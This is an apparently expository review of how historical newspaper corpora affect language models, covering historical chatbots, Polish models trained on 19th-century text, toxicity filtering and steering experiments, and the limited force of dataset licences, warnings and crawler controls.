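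| Model | Filling in text | Writing passages | Knowledge and reasoning | Average dating error, in years | Authentic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
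| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

Higher scores are better except for the dating error, which measures how far the prose seems to be from the requested date. OpenAI's recent models beat talkie by a wide margin on content, and even on sounding like the right decade. Much of talkie's trouble comes from misunderstanding the question, which is due to its size and later training as much as to old text. The gap in writing is also smaller than it looks. Human readers preferred the higher-scoring model about 5 percentage points more often for every 10 points of difference, so they would choose GPT-5.6 over talkie about 69% of the time.

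Modern models tend to caricature old prose by exaggerating how it differs from present norms, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women. A student who relied on one for Victorian opinions about race might get a similarly exaggerated account. *Chronologic* has no separate score for prejudice, so it can't show whether talkie would be more accurate on this subject.

Underwood and two colleagues had argued in 2025 that prompting and fine-tuning do not remove anachronism. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a historical model of classical Chinese, cites this position. The new results make the three researchers more hopeful about modern models. They suggest that the first convincing historical chatbot may come from a model that can reflect on its own mistakes rather than one trained without information about the present. When the recent reasoning models were shown their own poor answers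 alongside authentic ones, they picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time.

This weakens the case for historical chatbots, but not for historical models as research instruments. Underwood and colleagues give the example of taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how probable it is in different decades, countries and genres. Users of commercial models can seldom see the probabilities this requires. Filtering would also damage this use the most, because removing a kind of sentence changes the probabilities the model assigns to similar ones. But so far, no model they tested is accurate enough to support such an experiment.

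### Surviving texts and the people of the time

Even a model with a perfect score could not substitute for the people who lived then. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that these models capture the structure of surviving archives, which depends on who could write, what they wrote and what libraries kept. He proposes a ladder of claims, from those about texts to those about discourse and then whole populations.

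With a model of nineteenth-century Boston newspapers, for instance, a researcher could safely say that the papers often put "lazy" near "Irish". To say that this was a common way of discussing immigrants in print, the researcher would need more evidence, such as a check that the pairing wasn't confined to one large newspaper. The researcher could not conclude from the model alone that most Bostonians thought the Irish were lazy, and could learn even less from it about what the Irish thought of Boston.

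Breen saw the bias towards people who got into print when he asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves. The people they described were overwhelmingly male, many lived in London, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. The Zurich group also warns that published text favours educated people and dominant views. Some readers in iamwil's thread concluded that such a model is worthless to historians, and one called it a séance posing as science.

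Historians already draw careful conclusions from biased archives, but the model combines millions of articles without their names and dates and produces text in a single confident tone. Keeping the original wording makes its output more faithful to what newspapers printed, but may also make users more likely to mistake what was printed for what everyone believed.

### Where the limit would go

The argument for placing limits on the model is that its developer knows more than the library about how it will be used. A library that releases newspapers can't tell whether a developer will use them to build a research tool or a homework helper. The developer knows which it will be, along with the model's cutoff, its later training and who will read its output. Advice against all generative training would stop the research tool in order to prevent the unsuitable homework helper.

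The most ambitious plan for such a limit is for Ranke-4B. According to SourcePulse, the Zurich group developing it regards the racism and misogyny in its output as useful for studying how people expressed these views, and intends to give only researchers access to prevent misuse. daily.dev reports that the group will also publish its training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The two plans are hard to combine because anyone with a checkpoint can run the model without permission. The group may intend to publish only some of this material, and it has invited suggestions about access. None of the material was public around May 2026.

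Luo and colleagues promise guardrails for later releases. But training a historical model to refuse offensive requests would teach it present-day values, which is the leakage its makers try to avoid. A separate filter on a chat website would leave the model unchanged but, as Arnett and colleagues pointed out, would not cover downloaded copies.

People can download talkie's base model, chat version and web-trained twin from the talkie-lm page. The announcement warns in two sentences that talkie reflects the culture and values of its training texts and can produce offensive output. This is essentially the content notice from the Boston newspapers, applied to the model. It is more useful there because people who chat with talkie are more likely to see it than a notice about the corpus.

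As long as the corpora are open, someone who is refused access to Ranke-4B can also train a substitute. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building a 340-million-parameter model from pre-1900 text for about $80, and Constantin posted the model and all the code online. The Bodleian Libraries at Oxford have a project to train open models on heritage collections for humanities research (*BodleianLLM*).

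A cheap substitute would be much weaker. In the test by Luo and colleagues, Mr. Chatterbox, a Victorian model the same size as Constantin's, correctly recalled only one of the 492 events that predated its cutoff. Restricting access to a capable model could therefore still prevent some misuse, at least until capable models become cheap to train.

Corpus makers could accept historical models in their documentation and still ask anyone who trains one to state the corpus and cutoff wherever people use the model, and to keep the model out of general-purpose assistants. Developers could ignore the request, but it would at least reach people who build their own models and never see the terms attached to talkie or Ranke-4B.

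## What offensive or dated training text does to a model's output

Advice against training generative models on old newspapers is based on a prediction that the models will repeat the newspapers' prejudices. How often they do so matters as much as whether they do it at all, and probably depends on what else is in their training data. The most direct evidence comes from models trained only on old text.

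### Polish models trained only on old text

Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, built *Wieszcz-XIX* from about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Most of its 294,369 documents are issues of newspapers and magazines, which Kocur took from the Internet Archive as OCR text. Kocur removed duplicates and anything that seemed to date from after 1918, such as documents mentioning Hitler, but left in the prejudice of the period.

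Kocur then trained three models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters from scratch on this text. Training them took six days on one rented graphics processor and cost about $104. The models are tiny by current standards and were not later trained as chatbots, which makes the effect of the corpus fairly easy to see.

Kocur first prompted the two larger models with a stock phrase from the press of the time, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter model continued with a familiar stereotype, a Jewish tavern-keeper who encourages drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model produced something like a dry statistical report, which gave the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as about 700,000 and, three lines away, the number of all Jews there as 82,000. A modern reader would probably recognise the tavern-keeper as a slander but might believe one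 of the statistics.

That phrase is very likely to elicit hostile text, so Kocur also used prompts that named no group. The largest model wrote 2,577 continuations, of which 320 (12.4%) matched a list of words for national, ethnic or religious groups. The rate for the 107-million-parameter model was almost the same. Kocur read 32 of the 320, chosen at random, and judged three prejudiced.

Three in 32 is 9.4%, and 9.4% of 12.4% is about 1.2%, or about 12 prejudiced continuations per thousand. The sample is so small that the real figure could easily be anywhere from 4 to 30 per thousand. It may also be higher in ordinary use, because Kocur took the prompts from documents that mention no group. The screen did not look for contempt for women, which Kocur notes was common in print at the time. Kocur reports no such screen for a modern Polish model, so there is no baseline for comparison.

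Kocur also had five modern language models judge an earlier batch of 301 flagged continuations, using the same written definition of prejudice. The share judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, depending on the model. Kocur reworded the definition between two rounds of judging, but no model's rate changed by more than 1.7 percentage points, so the wording probably didn't cause the disagreement. Kocur sensibly relied on the 32 passages read by hand.

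A separate spelling test shows better how closely the models follow their training text. Polish printers of the period spelled the word for "commission" as either *komisya* or *komisja*, and only the second form is standard today. In held-out text from the corpus, about 33% of such words had the modern form. The largest model used it 27% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. When Kocur put four passages with only the old spelling before the prompt, the figure fell to 3%.

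The model therefore learned roughly how common each spelling was, but a few sentences of context could override the average. Prejudice may well work the same way. If so, a model that rarely produces prejudiced text on neutral prompts could still do so often after a paragraph from an antisemitic newspaper, or after a user's question that sounds like one.

Even Bielik, a modern Polish model about four times the size of Kocur's largest, used the modern spelling only 45% of the time after being given the old passages, compared with 96% normally. Search tools that give old articles to a modern model could have a similar effect, although copying old spelling is much less harmful than copying an opinion.

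Kocur published the corpus and the models anyway, arguing that suppressing the prejudice would make them less useful for historical research. The models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, separate terms of use and a statement about their content. Kocur distinguishes between giving researchers a documented model and letting the public chat with it, and recommends against public chat without a filter and a visible explanation of what the model is. This recommendation, much like those for the other historical models, applies to the public interface and not to training.

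*Lüshi-1840* similarly warns that its classical Chinese model reproduces the sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. This is to be expected, since a model trained only on old text has no other views to reproduce.

### What filtering does to models trained on web text

Most developers would add old newspapers to a much larger amount of modern text. Nobody appears to have trained the same large model with and without historical newspapers and compared the prejudice in its output. But researchers have run this kind of experiment with toxic web pages, and those results are the closest available evidence.

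Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, changing one thing about the training text at a time. For some models, they filtered the web collection C4 with Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from online forums. Perspective scores each document from 0 to 1, and the researchers tried several cut-offs.

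They then measured how often each model produced toxic text. Two of the three sets of prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of unfinished passages from web pages, and the third concerned gender, race and religion. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on four collections of labelled examples. The table gives the average change from a model trained on unfiltered C4.

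| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but discarded nearly 40% of the training text. Filtering also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text, mostly on examples that people had written to fool a classifier. On the hardest collection of these examples, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while on a more ordinary collection it fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%. A developer who filters out toxic text may therefore get a model that produces less of it but is also worse at detecting it.

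The figures for toxic output probably make filtering look somewhat more effective than it was, because Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the results. If it fails to detect a kind of hostility, that hostility stays in the training data and isn't counted in the output. The strict filters also removed so much text that some of the changes may have come from training on less data.

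*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses a small training corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly harmed its performance. As a control, the researchers instead removed the same number of harmless sentences. Performance fell by about as much but bias fell by less, so the toxic sentences themselves were responsible for some of the bias.

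They also tried having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences, much as PleIAs did with its worst passages. This improved performance slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports a better result for a different rewriting method, which greatly reduced toxic output but made the writing slightly worse. The two results are compatible because toxicity and bias are different, and a model that no longer insults women can still describe every nurse as a woman.

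Longpre and colleagues also experimented with the Pile, a collection that includes some old text, by leaving out one kind of source at a time. Leaving out books, which made up 6.9% of the text, reduced toxic output by 6.2%, more than leaving out any other source. Leaving out a general web crawl, nearly four times as large, reduced it by only 2.1%.

The books included Project Gutenberg works from before 1919, but also a great deal of modern fiction, some of it sexually explicit, so Victorian novels may have contributed little to the result. Leaving out the books lowered toxicity modestly but made the models worse at answering questions, by 2.7% on average, so a developer would hesitate to do it.

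### Adding toxic text on purpose

The experiments so far tested models soon after pretraining. Companies train chatbots further before releasing them, partly to stop them from being offensive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this later training would work better on a model pretrained on some toxic text, because the model could more clearly distinguish what to avoid.

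Their explanation concerns how a model stores what it learns. While it processes text, a model represents each feature, such as toxicity, roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for feature *i* as:

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, over all other features *j*

Here *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are directions of length 1. The result is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. For example, if three features lie in a plane with their lines 60 degrees apart, each has an overlap of 0.5.

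If a model represents toxicity and, for example, informal speech in heavily overlapping ways, pushing it away from toxicity will also make its writing stiff. Li and colleagues trained a small model on artificial sequences and found that a rare feature overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it. They hoped that adding more toxic text would likewise reduce toxicity's overlap with other features.

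To test this on real text, they trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They gave the models a written instruction to be respectful. They also used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, and steering, in which a program shifts some of the model's internal values away from the toxic direction as the model writes.

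The table compares the model trained without 4chan data and the one trained with 10% 4chan data, the share that worked best with steering. Perspective scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 minority groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns show how badly each model predicted ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better in every column.

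| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% | *RealToxicityPrompts*, no 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, 10% | Prediction loss, no 4chan | Prediction loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
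| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the one trained without it, but became the less toxic of the two when any of these treatments was applied. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the one trained without it.

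The advantage is less impressive after accounting for the damage to the model. Strong steering without 4chan and medium steering with it resulted in about the same prediction loss (2.88 and 2.85). At that level of loss, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts*. The results for weak steering are better evidence for adding toxic text, because the 4chan model did better on both tests with hardly any increase in loss.

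Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can leave out the steering, and without it the model is the most toxic in the comparison. PleIAs filtered its training text because it worried about this. The result is more useful to a company that runs its own chatbot and controls every stage.

Li and colleagues also tried labelling toxic text, an idea close to the content warnings that PleIAs inserted before mildly toxic passages. They began each training passage with a sentence stating whether it was toxic, and began each test prompt with the label for harmless text. Toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Such labels can evidently help a model separate hostile text from the rest, but they are not reliable protection. A longer warning that explains the prejudice might do better or worse.

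### From web toxicity to historical prejudice

These experiments make it very likely that old prejudice in the training text increases prejudice in the output, as the Polish models also suggest. The finding about recognition very likely applies to old text too. A museum that wants a model to flag colonial terms in its catalogue would be unwise to choose one trained on text that contains none. A direct test would be useful, since none of the recognition tests used historical text.

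The sizes of the effects are much harder to generalize. Perspective scores text for profanity, insults, threats and identity attacks in the style of online comments. The Polish model's false statistics about Jews in Galicia contain no rude words, so Perspective might give them a low score. A filter based on it would then keep such a passage in the training text, and a test based on it would count the model's imitation as harmless. A 52% fall in toxic output could therefore leave this kind of prejudice almost unchanged.

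A web classifier can also make the opposite mistake, as when one gave a passage of Deuteronomy a near-maximum score. Replacing the classifier with a modern language model doesn't solve the problem, since Kocur's five judges disagreed widely.

The 4chan result applies even less well to newspapers, because nearly all the added text was toxic. A newspaper corpus is mostly shipping news, weather, crop prices and council meetings. If 1% of it were hostile, even a training mix made entirely of newspapers would be only 1% hostile, well below the 10% that worked best with 4chan. So the experiment is not a good argument for adding unfiltered newspapers to make a chatbot safer.

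Steering might also miss older kinds of offensive language, because the researchers located the toxic direction using modern statements about minority groups. A Victorian editor's condescension towards his servants, for example, may not lie in that direction.

Finally, toxicity tests don't detect language that is outdated but not offensive. Such language was half of Dell and colleagues' objection to generative training, and their concern about words changing meaning needs separate evidence.

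### Dated text with nothing offensive in it

When the largest of the Polish models was given the start of a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it supplied the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the union as a dynastic one. Both answers were fluent, but they replaced the modern event with the nearest thing a writer before 1918 would have known.

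A model that has also read modern text would not make these mistakes, but it can still respond as if it were in the past. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a modern OpenAI model, on bird names. Each example paired a request for a species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use. Afterwards, the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona.

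The bird names are not offensive and mention no dates, so a toxicity filter would have removed nothing from the fine-tuning text. GPT-4.1 was presumably pretrained on a lot of nineteenth-century prose, and a nineteenth-century setting may be the simplest explanation for a user who always wants Audubon's names. If so, the fine-tuning taught the model little about the past and mainly changed which of its existing styles it used.

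The effect was much weaker in downloadable models. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small ones on the old names alone, at most 10% of their answers to general questions seemed to come from the nineteenth century. The test did not measure whether a model adopted that century's views on race or women.

Smaller differences in date matter too. Longpre and colleagues trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news articles, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered the score by about 0.4 points on average, even after they fine-tuned the model on plenty of examples from the test year. This suggests that later training does not fully correct for the age of the pretraining text. The figure is a poor guide to the effect of newspapers from the 1920s, because the tests covered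 only about a decade and a developer would normally use modern text as well.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers report how their training text is distributed over time. This is easy with newspapers, which print the date on every issue, and harder with web pages, which may have no date.

### How much of the training text is old

The Polish models trained on old text alone. A commercial chatbot would be a very different case. The 65.6 billion tokens that Dell and colleagues count in American Stories would be only about 0.66% of a ten-trillion-token training run, a round figure assumed here for a large general model. The same corpus could make up a much larger share of other models:

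| Use of American Stories | Total training text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in a large general model | 10 trillion tokens | 0.66% |
| Four times, in the same model | About 10.2 trillion tokens | 2.6% |
| Once, in a corpus the size of talkie's | 260 billion tokens | 25% |
| On its own | 65.6 billion tokens | 100% |

Repeating a corpus is normal when text is scarce. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on about 2.6 passes through their historical text. A developer who considers newspapers especially good prose might also repeat them when training a general model, and should count the repeats when working out the newspapers' share of the training text.

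At 0.66%, the effect on an average answer is probably too small to measure. Longpre and colleagues tried removing only documents that Perspective scored above 0.95, meaning they were almost certainly toxic. These made up 0.9% of the text in the Pile, and removing them reduced toxic output by 1.9%. In C4 they made up 2.3%, and removing them made no difference. Most of American Stories, by contrast, is ordinary news.

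If we again assume that 1% of the newspaper text is hostile, that is 656 million tokens, or about one in every 15,000 in the ten-trillion-token run. A cut-off of 0.9 removed about 5% of C4, so ten trillion tokens of similar web text would contain about 510 billion tokens above that score, nearly 800 times as many as in the hostile newspaper text. A developer worried about hostile language in a general model should start with the web pages.

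However, an average over all answers can hide a large effect on a few subjects. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 passages about a small town in Indiana, and 6,000 of them come from the newspapers in American Stories. Those newspapers then make up 60% of the training passages about the town, whatever their share of the whole corpus. If a user asks about the town's Black residents in 1920, the model may have little other text to draw on. The Polish spelling test is consistent with this, because a few passages of context moved the output far from the average.

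Offensive or dated training text affects a model's output most on obscure places, forgotten people and languages with little text online. It has little effect on well-known subjects, where thousands of modern pages would outweigh the old ones. Testing a model with general prompts would miss the problem, so a developer who uses a historical corpus should also test prompts about the people and places the corpus covers.

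The order of training also matters. If a developer took a model already trained on ten trillion tokens and continued pretraining it on the newspapers, as Dell and colleagues suggest, the newspapers would again be less than 1% of its total training data. But they would be all of the most recent data. The same was true of the 208 bird names used to train GPT-4.1, which were a negligible fraction of its total training data. Mixing in modern text during this stage would probably make the model's general answers change less, but also make it somewhat worse at older English. A developer who wants a better chatbot should test the model again before releasing it.

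## Whether a written warning changes what users do

American Stories advises against training generative models on it, but its licence allows such training. Developers who ignore the advice break no rule, so it can only work by persuading them. Corpus makers have stronger measures available, but most of these are much weaker when the text is out of copyright.

### How far each instrument reaches

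The table lists five instruments in rough order of force, starting with the weakest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What happens on breach | Does it survive copying into a larger corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content notice | Nobody | Nothing, because it asks for nothing | Only if the copier repeats it |
| Advice in a datasheet | Nobody | Criticism at most | Only if the copier repeats it |
| Terms of use | People who accept them | The maker can end access or sue for breach of contract | Only if the copier has to impose the terms on others |
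| Licence with use clauses | Anyone who needs the licence to copy the text | The permission ends, and further copying may infringe copyright | Yes for text in copyright; hardly at all for old newspapers |
| Access on request | Approved applicants, who usually sign an agreement | The maker can end access or sue | The agreement can forbid copying, but may not bind someone who finds a leaked copy |

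A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a library puts its newspapers online under terms that forbid chatbot training. A researcher accepts the terms, downloads everything and posts a copy elsewhere. The library could sue the researcher, but a company that found the copy would not have agreed to the terms. And if the newspapers date from 1890, the company would not need the library's permission to copy them.

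Licences with use clauses are meant to bind that company. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which allow people to use and share a model or dataset for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. Under the 2022 version that the BigScience research project wrote for its language model BLOOM, anyone who passes the model on has to impose the same list on the next user. Copyright would support such a licence for a collection of modern novels, but a licence for newspapers from 1890 would depend mostly on contract, so again it would not bind the company with the leaked copy.

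Access on request is a stronger control than a written warning because the maker can refuse before anyone has a copy. The Zurich group plans this kind of access for its historical model Ranke-4B. But reviewing requests takes staff time, and libraries that favour open access may not want to question every historian about their plans.

### Advice under a licence that permits the training

Dell and colleagues chose the CC BY licence for American Stories "to encourage widespread use", and Silcock and Dell give the same reason for HEADLINES. The licence allows any use of the data, including commercial use.

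The licence text makes it hard to treat the recommendation as an extra condition. CC BY 4.0 treats any arrangement outside the licence as separate from it, and a paragraph in a research paper is not an agreement with anyone. The permission is also irrevocable, so the group could not later forbid generative training on copies that people already have.

A developer who agreed with the recommendation and included American Stories in a larger corpus could repeat the advice but could not make it binding on others. The CC BY license does not allow people who pass on the material to add terms that restrict what recipients can do with it.

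People who share a corpus under CC BY also do not have to repeat its advice about unsuitable uses. The licence requires them to keep the makers' names, any copyright notice, the references to the licence and its disclaimer of warranties, and, where practicable, a link to the original. That link might still lead a reader to the advice, but for American Stories it would normally lead to the Hugging Face card, which does not include the recommendation.

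Copyright gives the makers little power over the words themselves. Silcock and Dell explain that the headlines are in the public domain and that "anyone can legally use or reference them without permission". A developer who disliked the terms of American Stories could transcribe the Library of Congress scans again. A ban would therefore have been easy to avoid, and would have needed exceptions for the historical models that Dell and colleagues encourage.

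### What researchers did with withdrawn datasets

Some dataset makers have gone much further than giving advice and taken their data offline, with disappointing results. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined 946 papers that cited three image collections for recognising faces and people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the collections were DukeMTMC, which contains video of people on Duke University's campus, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. Both were removed from their official websites in 2019 after critics objected to how the makers had gathered the images and how others were using them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), stayed online.

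Researchers kept using both withdrawn collections. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers, Peng and colleagues found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers published in 2020. Scaled up to all the papers, these counts suggest about 370 and 275 uses that year. While the study was still under way, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by the same three researchers, reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at leading conferences.

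Most of the later uses involved derivatives, which are altered copies of a dataset or models trained on it. Removing the original did not remove the derivatives. Five datasets with images from MS-Celeb-1M were still available, as were 20 online repositories of models trained on it. A newspaper corpus would be at least as hard to withdraw, since anyone could legally republish the text.

Users also tended not to pass on binding terms. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 repositories that offered models trained on it, only three kept that condition. The other 18 used licences that permit commercial use.

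Developers may have thought this was allowed. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which people asked whether a non-commercial licence on data also covers a model trained on it. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes it does not, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" if it did. The researchers treat these discussions as anecdotal and advise dataset makers to state whether a restriction extends to trained models. The recommendation for American Stories is clear on this point because it is about training.

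The closest parallel to a written warning is the disclaimer for LFW, a face recognition dataset. In 2019, twelve years after releasing LFW, its makers added a disclaimer that nobody should use it to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial purposes. The disclaimer has no legal weight, and Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their LFW scores. Companies were already in the habit of reporting LFW results by 2019. They had supplied only 3 of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A warning published with a dataset would at least reach users before such a habit formed.

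This is good evidence that limits on use get lost. It is weaker evidence that clear warnings fail, because the makers of the withdrawn collections never clearly told researchers to stop using them. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", and a DukeMTMC creator apologized, but not through official channels. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many more papers would have used the collections if they had stayed online.

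Licences often go missing even when nobody has withdrawn anything. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, it found rates of missing licences above 70% and error rates above 50%. A sentence of advice near the end of a paper is probably even easier to lose than a licence, which is a short, standard label that most hosting sites have a field for.

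### Who trained on American Stories afterwards

At least two large projects have included American Stories in text for training generative models since Dell and colleagues advised against doing so. One is Lucie-7B, a model for French, English and several other European languages, which Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues describe in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). They began pretraining it in August 2024, a year after the American Stories paper appeared. Another is the GPT-NL Public Corpus, which a Dutch team published on Hugging Face in 2026 for training language models, including the team's own government-funded Dutch model.

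| | Lucie | GPT-NL Public Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Text from American Stories | 14.3 billion tokens, used one and a half times | 17.6 billion tokens |
| Share of the total | About 0.7% of the main training text | About 3.4% of the corpus |
| Licence label | CC BY 4.0 | Public domain |
| Filtering | Removal of badly garbled text | General removal of harmful language and personal data |
| Statement about old views | None in the account of the data | General warning about archive collections |
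| The makers' advice | Not mentioned in the account of the data | Not mentioned on the card |

Gouvert and colleagues cite the American Stories paper but take their description of the dataset from the Hugging Face card, so they may never have read the paper's limitations section. They mainly addressed scanning errors in the newspapers, filtering documents by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They scored each document with a small model trained on Wikipedia and discarded American Stories documents that scored above 2,310. This removes text so garbled that it barely resembles English. The filter would easily pass a fluent editorial in favour of segregation but might remove a weather report full of misread letters.

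The team did filter much of its web text for offensive content. It used the RedPajama web collection, which comes with quality and toxicity labels, and removed pages that contained words from a toxic-word list. American Stories has no such labels. If Dell and colleagues had supplied them, the team might well have used them, since it filtered web text that was already labeled.

Legal limits had a more visible effect. After training had begun, Gouvert and colleagues discovered copyrighted material in a corpus they had taken from Persée, a French platform for scholarly publications. They therefore left that corpus out of the dataset they published, but the model still trained on it twice.

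The Dutch team's card says its licence labels follow those of the original datasets, but the rows from American Stories are labelled "public-domain" instead of CC BY. The label fairly describes the newspapers, but it gives developers little reason to look for conditions or advice from American Stories' makers. The card also calls the collection "U.S. public domain literature", which doesn't make clear that the text comes from newspapers. However, each row includes a link to the original dataset.

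The GPT-NL team was more cautious in other ways. It warns that archive and public-domain collections are the most likely to contain outdated views, and it removes harmful language during processing. That removal step arguably follows the advice in the American Stories datasheet to filter the text, but not the stricter advice in the paper.

The filtering may not work well on old newspapers. The team also tries to remove the names of people who have no Wikipedia page, but in the sample rows on its card, a 1774 notice about a runaway apprentice still includes his name, in garbled capitals. Misread slurs could get past the filtering in the same way.

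Other projects that mention American Stories do not necessarily conflict with the advice about generative training. StoriesLM, a family of models trained on successive years of the dataset, fills in hidden words as BERT does, so the advice does not cover it. Luo and colleagues cite American Stories in their paper on TypewriterLM, but TypewriterLM is a historical model, which Dell and colleagues would accept.

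Two cases cannot show how often developers follow the advice. A developer who reads it and chooses another corpus is unlikely to publish a paper about that decision, so developers who follow the advice leave far less evidence than those who use the corpus.

Two accounts of the American Stories dataset suggest that where a warning appears matters as much as its wording. When the dataset came out, Discover quoted the paper's recommendation against training generative models on it. LaLIST's *dell research harvard the american stories dataset* (2023), a notice on a French research-information site, reproduced the dataset card's summary, which proposes using the data to pretrain large language models. Both repeated what the dataset's makers had written, but readers of the French notice got the opposite impression.

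Copies make the problem harder to correct. BigLAM offers a version of American Stories on Hugging Face in a simpler file format, which people can load without running the original's custom code. The copy is a snapshot from October 2023, so it lacks the material that Dell's group added in March 2025. BigLAM links to the original as the authoritative version. If Dell's group added its recommendation to the original card, users of the copy would have to follow that link to see it.

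### Instructions for crawlers

Website owners can also give instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that each crawler may visit. The internet standard for these files states that they do not control access, so a crawler can ignore them. The newer TDM Reservation Protocol, from a community group at the web standards body W3C, lets a publisher declare in a similar way that it reserves the right to text and data mining. The publisher can also link to its terms for granting permission.

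In the European Union, such a declaration can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use, for example in machine-readable form. A newspaper from 1890 normally has no rights holder left, so a library's declaration would be only a request.

Some developers follow instructions that websites give to crawlers. Gouvert and colleagues removed web addresses whose robots.txt file blocked CCBot, the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl, as of July 2024. They also removed addresses with no such file, which is stricter than most people would expect. The same team used American Stories without discussing its makers' advice. Unlike that advice, the crawler instructions had a legal rule behind them and a form that software could check for millions of pages.

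Website owners have used these controls much more since chatbots became popular. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains that supply text to common training collections. Within about a year, robots.txt files had put more than 5% of the text in the web collection C4 off limits, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. These figures don't measure whether crawlers followed the owners' requests.

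A library also cannot easily use robots.txt to allow some uses of its pages and prevent others, because the file lists crawlers by name. Blocking CCBot would keep new pages from historians who study Common Crawl as well as from chatbot developers. It would not affect the copies of American Stories on Hugging Face, which developers can download without crawling the library's website.

European disclosure rules do not fill this gap. In 2025 the European Commission published a template for the summaries of training content that providers of general-purpose models must make public. Providers describe their data sources, how they respected copyright reservations and how they dealt with illegal content. They do not have to pass on the limits that a dataset's makers have stated. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as text.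 American Stories was well below that share in Lucie, so a provider with a similar mix would not have to name it.

### What advice can still do

Unenforceable advice may still be useful, mainly because many developers would prefer to avoid a bad corpus. Someone building a homework helper does not want to learn from a complaint that the tool repeats the prejudices of 1910. The recommendation gives that developer free information from people who know the text well. Gebru and colleagues claim no more than this for datasheets. They acknowledge that a dataset's makers cannot anticipate every use and that a datasheet does not fully solve the problem of bias or harm.

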